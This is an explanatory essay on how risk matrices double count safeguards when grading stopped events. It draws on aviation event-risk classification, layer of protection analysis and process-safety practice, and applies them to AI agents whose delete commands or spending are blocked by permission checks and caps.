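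Some of this is clearly right. Primatech, which advises on process safety, has published guidance on avoiding reversed rankings by mapping severity and likelihood levels to grades more carefully. The numbering problem can't arise if no one multiplies the levels. Double counting is also a fault in the inputs, as Talbot's argument would predict, because the rater describes two different outcomes and the grid combines them as designed.

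Even a well-drawn grid does not catch the error. Cox proposed that, at a minimum, every risk in a matrix's top category should be larger than every risk in its bottom one. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains this standard step by step. With the illustrative dollar bands, the grid in the running example easily meets it, since any entry rated "extreme" costs at least $250,000 a year and no entry rated "low" costs more than $2,500. But the double-counted deletion still gets a 2, which is "low", while its real cost is about $110,000 a year.

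Cox's full set of rules is stricter and would make the problem worse for a blocked event. The rules require the lowest grade for every cell in the lowest severity band, however often the event happens, and for every cell in the lowest likelihood band, because both bands include risks close to zero. On such a grid, anyone who judged the deletion's severity by its error message would give it the lowest grade even without counting the check twice.

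Giving the categories numerical definitions doesn't help either, because both of the rater's figures fall in the right bands.

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, traces the matrix to Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of a risk as a set containing a scenario, its probability and its outcome. In symbols this is {sᵢ, pᵢ, yᵢ}, where the shared subscript i means that the probability and the outcome must belong to the same scenario. For the deletion, one set describes the attempts where the check fails and another describes those where it holds. A matrix keeps p and y as row and column but drops s, so nothing on the grid shows that the rater took p from one set and y from the other. Wall himself objects that the definition leaves out how the decision-maker feels about the outcome, and he would add that as a fourth element, but the scenario matters more for double counting.

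As a remedy, Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, asks for a precise risk statement that names the consequence, the asset, the source and the event. In the running example, this might be "permanent loss of the customer database because an AI agent issues a delete command that gets past the permission check". A rater who had written this could hardly enter "negligible" for severity. Talbot also splits a fall on a wet kitchen floor into three risks (a minor injury, a major injury and a death) because each has its own likelihood.

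He doesn't always follow this through. Later in the same article, he rates the risk of a minor injury from such a fall. The assessors raise its likelihood to "possible" after finding more than seven such falls in ten years, then raise its consequence because an internal committee might investigate one. Unless a committee investigated every fall, the rating combines the frequency of the falls with the severity of a less frequent outcome. The mistake is tiny and overstates the risk, but it shows how easily likelihood and consequence can end up describing different events, even for someone who has just explained why they shouldn't.

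Talbot also relies on the stage after the matrix to catch errors. In that stage, a risk manager evaluates each risk in more detail before spending money on it. This would catch many errors, but an event whose safeguard was counted twice may not get that far. Talbot notes that assessors rarely document risks with low likelihood and low consequence, such as paper cuts, and exclude most of them from further analysis because plotting them on a matrix wastes time. A blocked deletion gets the same low ratings when its safeguard is credited on both axes.

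### What would remove the error

Better scales would not catch the error either. Suppose the company replaces the scores 1 to 5 with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, to match the tenfold steps between its bands. The deletion that gets past the check now scores 10,000 × 10 = 100,000, and the double-counted version scores 1 × 10 = 10. These happen to match the dollar figures for the same two entries, $100,000 and $10 a year. The new scale fixes range compression, and someone with both scores could see how large the error is, but a rater who has made the mistake has only the score of 10.

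Krisper, Wall, and Thomas and colleagues all recommend some form of quantification, but it helps only if each outcome is paired with its own probability. Krisper, whose research group is developing a quantitative tool, wants assessors to estimate ranges and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. If an assessor combines the frequency of one outcome, 0.005 to 0.02 a year, with the loss from another, $500 to $2,000, the simulation will produce a detailed distribution of annual costs centred near $10, but those costs won't correspond to either outcome.

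Wall's example of an earthquake model avoids this. The model draws the number of earthquakes over 20 years, then the strength of each, and works out the damage from the strength, so nobody enters a severity separately. For each delete command, a model of the running example would draw whether the check fails and then look up the cost. In a thousand simulated years it would produce about 10,000 attempts, of which 10 would cost $10 million each and the rest $1,000 each. The assessor can't double count in this model because no step lets them pair a loss with the wrong frequency.

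It is a lot of work for one blocked command, though, and the company would still have to estimate how often the check fails. Thomas and colleagues don't accept that critics must offer a replacement, and compare the demand to requiring a new treatment before anyone can argue against bloodletting. When Bratvold presented the work at a 2013 conference, some practitioners replied that matrices were still good for communication, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. He answered that using them meant "having the wrong conversation". A team that has to grade dozens of blocked actions a week probably can't avoid using some sort of quick grid.

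Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), a guest article by a consultancy, suggests that teams spend less time deciding whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and instead map out how an accident could happen, identify the critical controls, and check that those controls are adequate and reliable. The permission check would then have its own assessment, so there would be less reason to reflect its value in the severity or likelihood score.

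The easiest remedy is the better definition that Talbot asks for, as long as it defines the outcome as well as the categories. If the form makes the rater write down one outcome before choosing either category, and both categories must describe it, the rater can't pair the severity of an error message with the likelihood of a lost database. The rater also can't enter the average harm per attempt as the severity, because an average is not an outcome. But the rater could still write "the agent received an error message" as the outcome and correctly grade it as negligible and almost certain, so the form also has to state which outcome to grade when a safeguard has stopped the event.

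## How aviation grades an event that was stopped

Most of the safety reports an airline collects describe flights that landed safely, so its safety staff spend much of their time grading events that were stopped. An ordinary risk matrix suits this work badly. ARMS (2008), a working group of aviation safety professionals, illustrated the problem with the example of a near-overrun, when a landing aircraft almost runs off the end of the runway.

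The safety officer has to enter a severity and a likelihood for this landing, but it isn't clear which outcome each rating refers to. The severity could be that of the landing as it turned out, which hurt nobody, of a slow roll onto the grass that damages the landing gear, or of a fast overrun that breaks up the aircraft. The likelihood could be that of another near-overrun, a slow overrun or a fatal one. That makes nine possible pairs, so two officers can agree on every fact about the landing and still grade it differently. Only three of the pairs describe a single outcome. The risk is understated most when an officer pairs the severity of the harmless landing with the likelihood of the fatal overrun, which is the same double counting as in the blocked deletion.

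Grading by what happened doesn't help much either, because the outcome can depend on a few seconds. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a report on runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is wrongly on a runway. Depending on the order and timing of events, the second aircraft may fly over the first at 100 feet, or abandon its landing a nautical mile away. The first aircraft may stop 10 feet before the runway while the second passes, or the two may collide. Someone grading by outcome would call three of these harmless and the fourth a disaster, even if the same mistake started all of them. ICAO's rules on accident investigation include a similar note, quoted by Chakib (2022) in *ARMS-Event Risk Classification*, that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result".

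### Two questions about one event

The working group published its answer, Event Risk Classification (ERC), in full in 2010. ERC keeps a grid with two axes but replaces both labels with questions that name the outcome. Chakib (2021) sets out both questions in *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a training presentation from ICAO's Middle East office.

The severity question is how bad the most credible accident would have been if the event had escalated. The answer has to describe the accident itself, such as "the aircraft left the runway and several passengers had serious injuries" for the near-overrun, rather than an intermediate point such as "the aircraft stopped close to the end."

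The safeguard question is how effective the remaining safeguards were between the event and that same accident. The rater considers both how many there were and how robust they were, and picks one of four answers:

- "Effective" means a good safety margin, typically several good safeguards.
- "Limited" means an abnormal situation that was harder to manage, but with a considerable margin left.
- "Minimal" means that some safeguards were still in place but did little in total.
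- "Not effective" means that the accident happened, or that only luck or exceptional skill prevented it.

The safeguard that stopped the event counts among those remaining, even though it has already been used by the time anyone writes the report, because the question is what stood between the event and the accident. Safeguards that had already failed don't count. If the crew of the near-overrun came in too fast and ignored the rule to abandon such a landing, the rule doesn't count, however well it works on other flights. The brakes count, and so does any clear ground beyond the end of the runway.

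The two answers pick out a cell in the grid.

| Most credible accident | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| Major | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row values are based on a ratio of 1:5:25 between minor, major and catastrophic accidents. The ratio is exact in the "effective" and "not effective" columns and approximate in the other two. Along a row, the value doubles from "effective" to "limited" and then rises about fivefold at each step. The bottom row is really one cell, because the state of the safeguards doesn't matter if the event couldn't have become an accident.

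The 2008 ARMS slides showed an earlier draft of the grid with rounder numbers, several of which appeared more than once. A score of 30 could mean a catastrophe with effective safeguards, a major accident with limited ones or a minor accident with minimal ones. In the final grid, each of the 13 values appears once, so a reader can work out both of the rater's answers from the number. On the health service's five-by-five grid, by contrast, a score of 10 could come from either of two cells, and a score of 4 from any of three.

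Suppose two airliners come too close to each other and a controller separates them in good time, with several other safeguards still in place. The most credible accident is a mid-air collision, so the event scores 50. That score already accounts for the safeguards, because the same event with no effective safeguard left would have scored 2,500. If the rater also lowers the severity to minor because nobody was hurt, the score falls to 2, only one point above an event that could never have become an accident.

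This mistake is still easy to make, since nothing stops a rater from ticking the wrong row, but ERC makes it harder to defend. The rater would have to claim that a mid-air collision would have caused only minor injuries. A reviewer can also spot the mistake later because the values are unique. A 2 can only mean "minor accident, effective safeguards", so a reviewer who knows that the report is about two airliners can see that the row is wrong.

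### One past event and all the similar ones

ERC does not account for how often near-overruns happen. Chakib explains that the method considers only the remaining safeguards, not the probability of the event or the overall probability of the accident. ERC grades a single event that has already occurred, so there is no point in asking how likely it was.

The risk from all similar future landings is a different quantity, and ARMS has a separate method for it, Safety Issue Risk Assessment. According to ICAO, this method multiplies four factors (prevention, avoidance, recovery and minimisation of losses) where older methods multiplied severity by likelihood. Here is an illustration with invented figures. An airline's crews approach too fast 200 times a year, and in one case in ten they land anyway. One in a hundred of those landings ends in an overrun, and an overrun costs $5 million. The annual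 risk is

200 × 0.1 × 0.01 × $5 million = $1 million

Each safeguard counts toward only one factor. The rule about abandoning fast approaches accounts for the 0.1, the brakes account for the 0.01, and neither changes the $5 million.

The risk of one past landing is only the end of that chain, 0.01 × $5 million = $50,000. Adding up the airline's 20 such landings a year gives $1 million again. The sum of the event grades therefore accounts for frequency, and no rater has to estimate it. Chakib describes the total as the "historic" amount of risk the organisation took, and both he and ICAO recommend tracking it over time.

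The sum works only if the grades leave out frequency. Suppose the airline instead uses an ordinary matrix, and its safety officer grades every near-overrun by the annual risk of overruns. Each report then counts for the full $1 million, and 20 reports add up to $20 million. This includes frequency twice, once in each grade and again in the number of reports. Unlike the averaging error, this mistake raises the estimate.

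It can also reverse priorities. Suppose the same airline has one dangerous near-collision a year, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that it would have become a $2 billion accident. Its annual risk is $2 million, twice that of the overruns. On a chart that adds up frequency-weighted grades, the near-collision still shows as $2 million, because it happens only once, while the overruns show as $20 million. If somebody has also counted the near-collision's safeguards twice, it will hardly appear on the chart. The two errors don't cancel out, because one inflates common events and the other shrinks well-guarded ones.

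### The European scheme

EU law takes the same approach but leaves much less to the rater's judgment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the European risk classification scheme, which national authorities have applied since January 2021. Under Article 3, the scheme addresses the safety risk of an occurrence "and not its actual outcome". The rater identifies the worst likely accident that the occurrence might have led to, and then how close the occurrence came to causing it.

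The rater finds the severity in a table. They choose the most likely type of accident from a list of ten, such as a mid-air collision, a runway collision or an excursion, in which an aircraft leaves the runway. They then estimate how many people could have died, based mostly on the size of the aircraft and whether it was near a populated or high-risk area. The table converts the two into a letter: X for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for one and E for none. A separate letter, A, covers occurrences with no likelihood of an accident.

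The probability rating is based on eight barriers, each with a fixed weight. The rater identifies the barrier that stopped the occurrence, then works out which later barriers remained. Earlier barriers score nothing because the occurrence had already passed them. The rater adds the weights of the stopping barrier and the remaining ones, which gives a sum from 0 to 18. Every two points of that sum raise the barrier score by one, up to 9.

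Take a runway incursion in which a large passenger aircraft is about to collide with another aircraft, and a warning system alerts the crew in time.

| Barrier | Weight | Status in this example | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| 2. Tactical planning | 2 | Before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | Before the stopping barrier | 0 |
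| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 | Before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| 5. Warning systems | 3 | Stopped the occurrence | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | Assumed to remain | 1 |
| 7. Protections | 1 | Assumed to remain | 1 |
| 8. Low energy | 1 | Not applicable to runway collisions | 0 |

The sum is 5, which gives a barrier score of 3. More than 100 people could have died, which together with that score makes the grade X3. This grade is in the yellow band, for elevated risk, and has a numerical value of 1,000.

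If a rater reasons that nobody was hurt and enters zero possible deaths, the X becomes an E. The grade is then E3, which is green and has a value of 1. The barrier score already accounts for the warning system, so marking down the severity as well makes the risk look a further thousand times smaller. Chakib suggests treating a yellow occurrence as a candidate for investigation and entering a green one in the database for continuous improvement, so the mistake could well determine whether anyone looks into the incursion.

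Asking what would have to be true for the value to be 1, with the severity left at X, also shows the size of the mistake. The next table shows the same runway collision stopped at different points, assuming every later barrier remained.

| What stopped the occurrence | Sum of weights | Grade | Value | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 17 | X9 | 0.001 | Green |
| Tactical planning | 12 | X6 | 1 | Green |
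| Procedures | 10 | X5 | 10 | Green |
| Situational awareness | 7 | X4 | 100 | Yellow |
| Warning system | 5 | X3 | 1,000 | Yellow |
| Late recovery | 2 | X1 | 100,000 | Red |
| Protections, or luck | 1 | X1 | 100,000 | Red |
| Nothing | 0 | X0 | 1,000,000 | Red |

The double-counted E3 has the same value as X6, so the rater has in effect graded the event as an incursion that good planning prevented before the aircraft came near each other. In this event, planning, procedures and the crew's own awareness had all failed to prevent the incursion.

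The regulation's description of the seventh barrier, "Protections, or luck", includes "providence", so an occurrence that only good fortune stopped gets a single point for it. ERC is stricter and doesn't count pure luck as a safeguard. The seventh barrier also covers protections that make the outcome milder. These affect the barrier score but not the severity letter, so under this scheme even a limiting safeguard normally counts on the probability side.

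The severity table makes it somewhat harder to mark an event down. Five of the ten accident types, including mid-air collisions, fires and collisions with terrain, have no row for zero possible deaths, so a rater can't give a near mid-air collision an E without departing from the table. Runway collisions, excursions, ground damage, other injuries and security events do have that row, which is why the example above can go wrong. Even for these, the letter mostly depends on facts anyone can look up, such as the number of seats, so a reviewer who sees an E beside a 180-seat airliner has good reason to question it. On an ordinary five-by-five grid, a reviewer who wants to challenge "negligible" can only dispute the rater's opinion.

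### Worst likely or most credible

ERC's most credible accident and the European scheme's worst likely accident are the same for two airliners on a collision course, but they probably differ for the near-overrun.

Suppose the aircraft had 150 people on board and stopped because the crew braked very hard at the last moment. An ERC rater may decide that the most credible accident was a low-speed overrun with a few serious injuries, and that the remaining safeguards were limited. That is a major accident, so the event scores 21. A rater who thinks first of a ravine beyond the runway would call the accident catastrophic and score the event 102, while one who pictures damaged landing gear and some bruises would score it 4.

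Under the European scheme the accident type is an excursion. The table's highest category for excursions is 20 to 100 possible deaths, whatever the size of the aircraft, so the letter is S. If the rater treats the hard braking as a late recovery and assumes that protections and the low energy of the event remained, the sum is 3 and the grade is S2, which is red. The grade depends mostly on the size of the aircraft, and the rater does not have to imagine the ravine.

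The European method should produce more consistent letters, because raters look up most of the answer, but it loses detail. An airliner that a van might have clipped at walking pace gets the same X as one that another airliner might have hit at take-off speed, unless the rater uses judgement about how many people could have died.

The most credible accident is closer to what an experienced pilot would expect, but the word "credible" allows double counting. A rater might think that a collision wasn't credible because the warning system was there, choose a milder accident, and then credit the warning system again under the safeguard question. The word "likely" in "worst likely" has the same weakness. An airport risk report from the US National Academies, which uses the phrase "worst credible consequence", deals with this by having the rater determine severity before considering likelihood.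 ERC and the European scheme get a similar effect by having the rater suppose that the event has already escalated. Supposing that the aircraft collided means supposing that the warning system failed, so the warning system can't be a reason to rate the collision as less severe.

Either choice of accident can be sound as long as the safeguards are assessed against the same one. There are more safeguards between a near-overrun and a fatal crash than between a near-overrun and a slow roll onto the grass, because the crash also requires high speed or an obstacle. Someone who chooses the fatal crash but counts only the safeguards that would have kept the aircraft on the runway overstates the risk. This is less dangerous than double counting, but an airline that does it often will send investigators to the wrong events.

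### Limits of the two methods

ICAO considers ERC simple to use and its results useful and defensible when competent people apply it, but it also lists several weaknesses. An organisation has to model its own safeguards before it can start. Nobody has reviewed the method since 2010, and it has no custodian because the working group no longer meets. The designers intended it only for aviation, which matters for anyone who wants to use its questions for AI agents.

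People still use ERC. The insurance broker Gallagher (2026) recommends applying it to all safety events to decide which ones to investigate first, and thinks the wider ARMS approach works for ground handling, engineering and outside contractors as well as for flying. But there is no custodian to decide whether such extensions are sound or to correct the grid if experience shows its numbers are wrong.

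Those numbers do matter when people add grades together. In ERC, 50 near-collisions with effective safeguards carry as much risk as one actual collision. In the European scheme, 1,000 occurrences at X3 equal one catastrophic accident. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since "effective" and a barrier score of 3 may not mean the same thing, but they show how much a total depends on the scale behind it. Chakib describes ERC's values as relative. An airline can reasonably use them to see whether its total is rising, but it shouldn't read them as probabilities.

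ICAO also objects that ERC rests on a linear model of accidents, in which an event meets one safeguard after another. Real safeguards often weaken together. A tired crew may plan badly, miss a warning and then recover late, so three of the eight European barriers could fail for the same reason. The European scheme seems open to the same objection, since it adds up the weights as though each barrier worked independently. The runway example gives points for late recovery and for protections on the assumption that both barriers would have held after the crew had already missed an alert. That assumption may be too optimistic if the crew missed the alert because they were overloaded.

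Judgements about the remaining safeguards are subjective in both methods. The European scheme labels barriers that the rater knows remained separately from those the rater assumes remained, but both earn full points. The X3 grade for the runway collision relies on two such assumptions. If the rater assumes that either late recovery or protections would have failed, the sum drops to 4, the grade becomes X2, and the occurrence moves from yellow to red and its value rises tenfold. We can't tell from what happened on the runway which assumption is right, because the warning system stopped the occurrence before anyone needed the later barriers.

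ICAO argues that ERC greatly reduces subjectivity because the event has already happened, so nobody has to guess how likely it was. Chakib describes the European scheme as "less bias-prone". Both claims are plausible, since removing the frequency estimate must remove some disagreement, but neither source gives data. There doesn't seem to be a published study in which several raters grade the same events with either method.

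The nearest evidence on how well raters agree is mixed and comes from a different task, sorting the causes of incidents using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* tested air traffic controllers and human factors specialists in a small military organisation and found low agreement in both groups on which category to choose. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, recruited 125 safety professionals from a variety of industries and found the system reliable, with training among the factors that affected the result. If grading risk is anything like coding causes, agreement between raters may depend as much on their training as on the wording of the questions.

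*Expert-Based Risk Assessment for Flight Safety Using Kendall's W and Pearson's Chi-Square* (Petuhovs, 2025) measures how far experts agree when they rank flight hazards, using a statistic that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. It would not be hard to have different people grade a few dozen stopped events with ERC, the European scheme and an ordinary matrix, then use the same statistic to measure how far they agree under each.

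Europe may be in the best position to do this, because its authorities handle the same occurrences that airlines have already graded. Only the authorities have to use the European scheme, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Airlines can keep using ERC, and SKYbrary's *Regulation 2021/2082 Arrangements for Implementation of ERCS* (2022) describes official procedures for converting their scores. The authorities prefer to convert scores directly, and do it by hand when they can't. With direct conversion, if the airline marked the severity down for a safeguard that worked, the converted grade would presumably contain the same mistake. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex makes the risk grade in each report subject to review by the authorities, so a reviewer could catch it.

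## When a safeguard may lower severity

A rater can reasonably lower severity when a safeguard makes the harm smaller. A dike, the wall around a storage tank, does not stop the tank leaking, but it contains the spill. In *Are Your Credits Worthy?*, Lay, Long and colleagues (2012), writing as staff of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, consider it reasonable to take credit for dikes because they reduce an event's severity. Forbidding raters from ever lowering severity because of a safeguard would be one way to prevent double counting, but it would be too strict as a general rule. The European aviation scheme comes close to this, since it normally counts even protections that make an accident milder on the probability side.

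### A test for severity credit

Which axis a safeguard belongs on depends on what would happen if it failed. If the safeguard is meant to block the harm, that outcome sets the severity, and the safeguard can lower only the likelihood. For example, if the permission check fails, the company loses its customer database, so the severity of a blocked deletion is still catastrophic, however good the check is.

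A limiting safeguard needs two entries, one for the harm that remains when it works and one for the full harm when it fails. Only the first entry gets the lower severity. Suppose the company from the running example keeps backups on separate storage, and the backups restore the database nine times out of ten at a cost of $400,000 in downtime and repairs. Deletions get past the permission check 0.01 times a year, as before.

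| After a deletion | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected cost a year | Score on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup restores the data | 0.009 | $400,000 | $3,600 | 3 × 2 = 6, moderate |
| The backup fails | 0.001 | $10 million | $10,000 | 5 × 1 = 5, moderate |

The backup cuts the expected loss from deletions from $100,000 a year to $13,600 and replaces a single score of 10 with two scores, 6 and 5. A rater who recorded only the top row would leave out most of the remaining risk. A rater who multiplied the $400,000 by the 0.001 would get $400 a year, which again counts the backup twice.

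Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, NOPSEMA, uses a similar test. Under its *Risk assessment* guidance (2020), operators have to consider what could happen if preventive measures "are not present, are wrongly implemented, or fail to function as intended". "Wrongly implemented" suits software well, because a permission check can run without error on the wrong list of allowed commands. NOPSEMA also warns against basing likelihood on the reliability of the controls, since assessors may overestimate it. Taken literally, this would give the check no credit for reducing either severity or likelihood. The warning makes more sense as advice for the first estimate, because NOPSEMA also expects operators to assess the residual risk once the controls are in place.

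A limiting safeguard must also be in working order before a team credits it with lowering severity. For a dike, Lay and colleagues would have the team confirm that it can hold 110% of the largest credible spill and that someone keeps its drain valves closed. They also describe a plant that unloaded chlorine from railcars. Operators there tested the emergency shutoff valves every day by pushing a button, but nobody checked that the valves moved. Corrosion had jammed them, and when a hose failed, a large amount of chlorine escaped beyond the site. Similarly, a company that reads "backup completed" every morning but has never tried to restore anything doesn't know whether its backups work.

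### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which chemical companies developed in the 1990s, makes it hard to credit a safeguard on both axes. The analyst first fixes the consequence, then estimates how many times a year an event that could lead to it happens. She multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed. She then compares the result with the highest frequency the company will tolerate for a consequence that bad.

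Severity matters only at the start and the end, where it determines the target, and the analyst cannot reduce it in between. Even a dike is counted as a factor in the likelihood calculation. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) explains that some layers prevent an accident and others make it less severe, but both enter the calculation the same way. The dike makes an uncontained spill less likely, and a spill that stays inside the dike is a separate scenario with its own, more lenient target.

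Chambers, who works for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a site where ships pump petrol into storage tanks about 50 times a year. The fixed consequence is that a tank overflows and the vapour explodes, killing someone on site. Chambers lists five ways an overfill can start. In one, the crew opens the valves to a tank that is already full, which happens once in 200 transfers, or 0.25 times a year. In another, the tank's level gauge sticks, which he assumes happens 0.1 times a year. A high-level alarm fails one time in ten, and he assumes that a separate automatic trip, which shuts off the flow, fails one time in a hundred. His figures are only illustrative.

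| How the overfill starts | Times a year | Chance the alarm fails | Chance the trip fails | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew fills the wrong tank | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00025 |
| The level gauge sticks | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total | | | | 0.00125 |

The alarm gets no credit in the second row because it relies on the stuck gauge. The gauge sticks less often than the crew makes its mistake, but a stuck gauge causes four times as many overflows because it also disables the alarm. Crediting the alarm in both rows would have given a total of 0.00035, less than a third of the correct figure.

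Suppose the company tolerates one such explosion every 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. If every overflow exploded, explosions would be about 12 times as frequent as the company tolerates. Overfills get past the alarm 0.125 times a year, so to meet the target in that case, the trip could fail at most 0.0008 of the time.

Engineers in functional safety, the field concerned with automatic safety systems, use this calculation to set a system's reliability target, called its safety integrity level. The calculation works only if they rate the hazard as though the system weren't there. Suppose the team called the consequence minor because the trip would stop the flow, and the company tolerated a minor spill once in 100 years. The required failure probability would rise from 0.0008 to 0.08. By assuming the trip would work, the team would have justified buying one a hundred times less reliable.

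### What counts as a layer

LOPA's arithmetic is valid only if the layers are independent of the initiating event and of each other. Ellis (2016), in *Practical Experience of Retrospective HAZOP and LOPA studies for an Offshore Platform*, describes how teams at a large oil and gas company tested each safeguard that earlier hazard studies had listed. They asked whether it prevented the accident in question, whether it was fully independent of the cause and the other layers, and whether they could assign it a reliability figure. To get a figure, a safeguard usually had to be on a register for routine inspection or testing. Many safeguards, especially alarms, failed these tests, and Ellis thinks a long list of safeguards can give a false sense of security.

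People have to be independent too, so Bridges and colleagues don't let an analyst rely on the same work group more than once in a scenario. If the crew that opened the wrong valves would also answer the alarm, the analyst can't credit the alarm in the first row of the table either. The total then rises to 0.0035 overflows a year, ten times the figure from crediting the alarm everywhere. For a blocked deletion, the equivalent mistake would be to credit a review by the engineer who gave the agent the wrong instructions.

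Each layer's failure probability also has to include everything that could disable the layer. Bridges and colleagues report that at several companies a pressure relief valve failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, but staff had left a nearby isolation valve closed between 1% and 4% of the time, even with a tag on it to keep it open. The committee writing the industry's guidelines therefore set the failure probability for a relief valve with isolation valves at 0.1 until a site could prove a lower one. Ellis's company went further and used 1, which gives no credit, when nobody could find the calculations behind a safeguard's design. This may overstate the risk, but it gives the team a reason to find the calculations.

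In the running example, LOPA again gives ten delete commands a year × 0.001 = 0.01 deletions a year. This is right if the check misses one command in a thousand, perhaps because of how the agent phrases it, but wrong if the check is out of action 0.1% of the time and nobody notices until the next test. Bridges and colleagues call the second case "high demand" and recommend using the failure rate of the layer itself. With ten commands a year, the agent will soon run into a broken check, so the company loses a database about as often as the check breaks. If the company tests the check once a year, their formula gives 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 deletions a year, a fifth of the simpler estimate.

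Analysts don't always follow these rules. After an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, operators of similar sites sent their LOPA studies to HSE. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined seven in detail and found that some handled dependencies between causes and layers inconsistently. Most used some data that were inappropriate or highly uncertain. One company had set a single target of one in a million for safety, environmental and financial risks without stating which outcome the risk referred to. LOPA's protection against double counting depends on fixing a consequence, which this company had arguably not done.

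### Conditional modifiers

A tank can overflow without hurting anyone, so an analyst whose company defines severity as a death may apply conditional modifiers, which are the probabilities that the spill ignites, that someone is present and that the person dies. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) agrees with Bridges and colleagues that modifiers shouldn't be used when the risk criteria refer to the release itself.

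In the petrol example, suppose the spill stays within an area where the site restricts electrical equipment. Bridges and colleagues suggest a 0.1 chance of ignition for an overflow like this, which lowers the frequency from 0.00125 to 0.000125 a year, just above the target of 0.0001. Their guidance sets the chance of someone being present at 1 for tasks such as unloading, because workers are known to be nearby. An analyst therefore can't meet the target by multiplying by 0.5 on the grounds that the area is empty half the time. The chance of death is also 1 for an explosion when the person is outside a protected area, so the site still misses its target.

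The dike shows how easily a modifier can overlap with a layer. The 0.1 chance of ignition applies only if the petrol stays in the restricted area. If the petrol could escape when the dike fails, Bridges and colleagues raise the chance of ignition to 1 and add the dike as a separate layer that fails one time in a hundred. Keeping the 0.1 as well would count the dike twice, even though the severity stayed the same.

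Conditional modifiers can overlap with each other too. AIChE warns that analysts can't estimate the chance of death separately from the chance that someone is present, because the chance of death depends on how large an area they draw around the accident. Bridges and colleagues add that presence estimates below 1 have usually proved wrong in real catastrophes. When one incident occurred, two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers were troubleshooting a problem together. Bridges and colleagues think it's best not to use conditional modifiers at all.

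The same overlap could occur with AI agents. Suppose an agent emails a file of customer records to the wrong company. The sender might multiply the likelihood by the chance that the recipient misuses the records. If the sender's severity category for "customer data exposed" already reflects that recipients often delete such files, it has counted the deletions twice.

### Assuming the worst every time

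A rater worried about double counting might enter the worst imaginable outcome for every event. Bridges and colleagues often see this in the process industries and attribute it partly to poorly defined consequences. For example, many teams assume that a pipe will rupture completely if it gets colder than its design temperature, although this may happen only once in 50 or 100 cases. Others assume that a vessel will burst as soon as the pressure exceeds the relief valve's setting. But manufacturers test vessels at 130% or 150% of that pressure, and Bridges and colleagues wouldn't expect a catastrophic rupture below 300% or 400% of the vessel's maximum working pressure.

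Some organisations now analyse a leak and a rupture as two scenarios, each with its own probability, so that severity and likelihood refer to the same outcome. This also addresses a complaint in *Risk Assessment in HAZOPs* (Duhon and Cronin, 2015) that a single scenario can play out in several ways with dramatically different severities. For a blocked deletion, the two scenarios might be an outage like the one at PocketOS and the permanent loss of every record.

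Companies that overrate severity buy safety systems they don't need, and these sometimes shut a plant down for no reason, which creates new risks because accidents can happen during the restart. Similarly, a check that halts an agent halfway through merging accounts might leave the records in a worse state than before. And if a company grades every refused command as the loss of its database, including commands to delete a temporary file, the grades won't help anyone decide which log to read first.

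Sometimes a team can settle the matter by looking up a fact. Ellis gives the example of a pump working against a closed valve. If nobody knows the highest pressure the pump can produce, the team has to assume that the pipe could burst. Often that pressure turns out to be within the pipe's limits, so the pipe could not burst. For an agent, the team can check what its credentials allowed it to do and what was in the table it tried to delete.

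The opposite mistake is harder to catch by looking things up, because teams may not know what is possible. Bridges and colleagues think that before 2005 most analysts studying a petrol tank like the one at Buncefield would have expected an overflow to collect inside the dike and burn there, which is serious but not catastrophic. The petrol did collect inside the dike, but its vapour then exploded, and the fire engulfed 20 large storage tanks, burned for five days and cost around £1 billion. Nobody died, but it was early on a Sunday morning, and Bridges and colleagues think many people could have died on a working day. An analyst who lowered the severity because of the dike would have correctly predicted that it would hold the liquid but underestimated the remaining harm.

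### Four agent safeguards

The test for severity credit gives different answers for four common ways of restricting an agent. The figures below are again illustrative.

A refused command is the simplest, because the reasoning is the same as for the blocked deletion and the refusal counts only towards likelihood.

A spending cap usually limits the harm. Suppose an agent that rents computing capacity gets stuck in a loop twice a year, and each loop would cost $400,000 by morning. The company caps its spending at $10,000 a day, and the cap fails once in a hundred loops. The risk register should have separate entries for when the cap holds and when it fails. When it holds, the company loses $10,000 about twice a year, a minor, likely loss that scores 8. When it fails, the company loses $400,000 once in 50 years, a moderate, unlikely loss that scores 6.

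The same cap can also act as a blocking safeguard. If the agent tries to make a single purchase of $400,000 and the cap blocks it, nothing is spent, and the test gives $400,000 as the severity. The rater therefore has to classify the cap by what it did in this event rather than by its name.

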